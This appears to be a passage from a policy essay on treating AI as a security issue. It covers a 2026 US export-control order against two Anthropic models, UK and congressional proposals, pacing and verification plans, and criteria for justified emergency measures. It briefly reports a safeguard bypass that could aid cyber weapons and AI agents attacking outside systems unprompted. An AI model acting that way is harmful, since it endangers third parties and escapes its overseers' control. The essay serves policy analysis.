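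Burnham treated evidence of acceleration as a reason for caution, with humanity as the referent object. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists his proposed measures as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Like Dario Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord, the Compact combines a warning about loss of control with measures that resemble ordinary regulation.

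Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as Britain's need for support from both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus and cannot force its members to do anything. In October, President Trump had also rejected wider cooperation with China on AI safety.

The Compact's modest terms should help. They would not require either government to give up a lead or accept inspectors, so they avoid the dispute that sank the 1946 plan. For the same reason, the Compact might not slow anyone down. Its main value could be in establishing reporting and checking procedures that a later agreement on pacing would need.

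According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. If the G20 talks fail, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could cover at least one leading developer without other countries' consent.

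### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Other people accept that national security comes first but use it to argue for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, describe deterrence by sabotage. The clearest case of an American government restraining a company on these grounds is the Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026.

The order applied to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards, and to Mythos 5, a version without the safeguards, which was available to few customers. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

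*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers the department cited. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require licenses when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public comment. It had often sent such letters to block chip sales to particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department had said in guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access,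 which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account. He said that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

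On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic also added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and sent some routine programming requests to an older model.

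The order shows that a security argument can stop the sale of a leading model within hours. But it restricted who could use the models and did not limit how fast Anthropic could train better ones. It may also have hindered safety work. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he presented even this restraint as a way of staying ahead, saying the review had strengthened "America's leadership in AI."

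The order also alarmed American allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. If Europeans respond by building their own frontier models, an order meant to contain the technology will have added a competitor.

### A longer lead with verification and talks

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the AI company employees' July letter with a more deliberate plan for combining restraint with an American lead. Seven of its 23 recommendations would extend the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, better protection of model weights, and more electricity and data centers. Six would develop ways to verify what other developers are doing, including a data center built so that outsiders could check all of its activity. Another would use the existing dialogue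 with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare to verify compliance.

Under the institute's idea of pacing, experts would first decide which kinds of automated research were likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to deploying existing models. The institute thinks AI might still improve much faster under such limits than it does today.

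Work on verification could make the problem of who goes first easier to solve. If the United States and China could check each other's data centers before any limit took effect, neither would have to give up an advantage on trust alone. American intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help, which would be useful if China refused inspections. Talks have some political support. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues ask for a formal agreement on the development, testing and use of frontier models.

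The plan's weakness is its timing. The government could start extending the lead immediately, while the limits would take effect only at thresholds that nobody has set. An administration that wanted only to win the race could adopt the seven recommendations about the lead and ignore the rest. A longer lead might also make Chinese leaders more afraid of an American victory, and therefore less careful.

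*Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that in December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. She described the pause as a matter of national security.

The chip ban partly answers the objection that a pause would help China. If American companies stopped completely, China would close a seven-month gap in seven months at full speed, or 14 months if losing the chips halved that speed. Ending chip sales could therefore allow more time for negotiations, but China would still catch up if the negotiations failed. The ban would achieve less if Chinese companies found other sources of computing power.

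The pause on data center construction is harder to defend as a way of preventing loss of control. Data centers also run existing models for hospitals, businesses and safety researchers, so a construction ban would hold back many uses that carry little of this risk. The Institute for Progress cites such a ban as an example of the poorly designed policies that might follow a public backlash.

It also provokes the usual reply about China. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a data center moratorium, Senator John Fetterman, who caucuses with Sanders, called it "China First," according to Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal*. Slotkin is tougher than Trump on chip sales, so this charge may be harder to use against her.

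### Desecuritization and a joint committee

Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, which moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. In a 1995 essay, he argued that calling something a security problem lets those in power control it and shut out debate. One of his examples of desecuritization was the easing of tension in Cold War Europe. As Eastern European governments felt less threatened by the West, they had less reason to treat contact with it as a danger.

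People could still consider AI dangerous if it were desecuritized. Congress would write rules for testing, courts would make companies pay for the harm they caused, and auditors would check the companies' safety work. Competition with China would be one consideration among several, as it is in trade or education policy.

Liability works poorly for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $2 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance could narrow the difference, though there is also a limit to what insurers can pay. Audits can prevent harm by finding problems early, if someone outside the company has the power to act on the findings.

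In November, the Center for American Progress proposed a joint House and Senate committee on the danger of automated AI research, which it considers serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*). That month a senator proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats debated how to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). AI affects the work of committees on commerce, the armed forces, intelligence and the courts, and a single committee could spare members from negotiating among all of them.

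Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, suggests a commission that would bring together legislators, outside experts, former officials and AI developers. Its first report, due within six months, would cover what the government should be able to do, who is responsible for harm, how information about risks should reach regulators, and what to negotiate with China and other countries. Baird would require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the report.

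These plans rely on ordinary institutions, but some of their urgency comes from security politics. Baird's precedents are the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one of her goals is to maintain America's lead. Slotkin wants a committee on AI safety modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, while the talks on international control were failing.

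The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a mixed precedent for overseeing AI. It gave Congress expertise in and influence over a technology that few legislators understood. But it did much of its work in secret, and in 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Harry Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1953 its former executive director, William Borden, wrote a letter accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, which led to the hearing over Oppenheimer's security clearance. The committee also promoted nuclear power while overseeing it, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Legislators who copied it would need to separate oversight of AI from promotion of the industry.

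### When securitization is justified

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd adapts ideas from just war theory, which sets conditions for going to war, to address questions that the Copenhagen School leaves to others. Her criteria for a just securitization include a real threat to survival, measures that do less harm than good, and a reasonable chance of success. The referent object must also deserve protection, and the speaker must sincerely intend to protect it.

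Neither the race with China nor the fear of losing control of AI clearly meets the requirement of a real threat to survival. Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones, but there is little public evidence that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. AI agents have attacked outside systems without instructions to do so, but those attacks did not threaten anyone's survival. Both dangers are plausible. People who accept an unproven Chinese rush to superintelligence as grounds for emergency action cannot consistently demand proof that AI will escape control.

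Some measures are more proportionate than others. Stronger protection for model weights does little harm, whereas skipping safety tests to save time exposes everyone to the risk of an accident, including people in countries that have no part in the race. Among safety measures, embedded evaluators disrupt little compared with a halt to all data center construction. The June order, which cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, is harder to judge. It would be excessive if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic claimed, but perhaps not if the model could have helped a foreign intelligence service build a cyber weapon.

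Advocates of racing and advocates of pausing both have trouble showing that their policy has a reasonable chance of success. Racing works only if the lead lasts, but rivals can steal or copy models. A pause by one company or country works only if others stop or fall far enough behind, and nobody can yet reliably verify an international limit. Better laboratory security and research on verification do well on all of Floyd's main criteria, whichever threat one fears more. Neither requires emergency measures, because Congress could fund both through the normal budget.

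### Emergency powers and slow legislatures

People who would use emergency powers for safety have to consider who will hold those powers next, because a power can easily change purpose. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for safety reporting, and OpenAI later wanted to use it for gas turbines. Hobson raises a similar concern about plans to secure humanity as a whole, asking in the article's subtitle whether they would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

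Officials could also use such powers against companies they dislike. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the June order arrived, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to it.

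None of this proves that the order was political. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, so officials were not concerned about Anthropic alone. But because the letter was private and set no general standard, outsiders could not tell whether the government was applying the same rule to both companies. The government's voluntary system for reviewing new models has a similar problem. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes that system as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, which gives officials considerable informal power over any company with a model to release.

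Defenders of emergency action can reply that ordinary politics may be too slow. In September, some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but Congress passed none that month. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

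Even Baird's fast schedule looks slow compared with recent AI progress. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will almost triple during the six months before the commission's first report. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 and passed the main law based on its findings 25 months later, in December 2004. Over 25 months, the same trend would multiply task length by about 75. The trend may not last that long, but legislators who wait for a complete inquiry could easily find themselves regulating obsolete models.

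Legislators can partly avoid this choice by authorizing fast action in advance. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 similar Boeing aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Congress had long ago given the agency the power to ground unsafe aircraft, so it did not need to invoke a threat to national survival.

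Rozenshtein wants Congress to set similar standards and procedures for frontier models. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and rests on technical facts. Such a law could require officials to publish their reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and make each order expire unless officials renewed it. It would also need an agency with enough expertise to use the power well. The aviation agency had certified the Boeing design and could specify which part to inspect. For AI, the Institute for Progress thinks the government's testing center, CAISI, needs a budget of at least $84 million a year.
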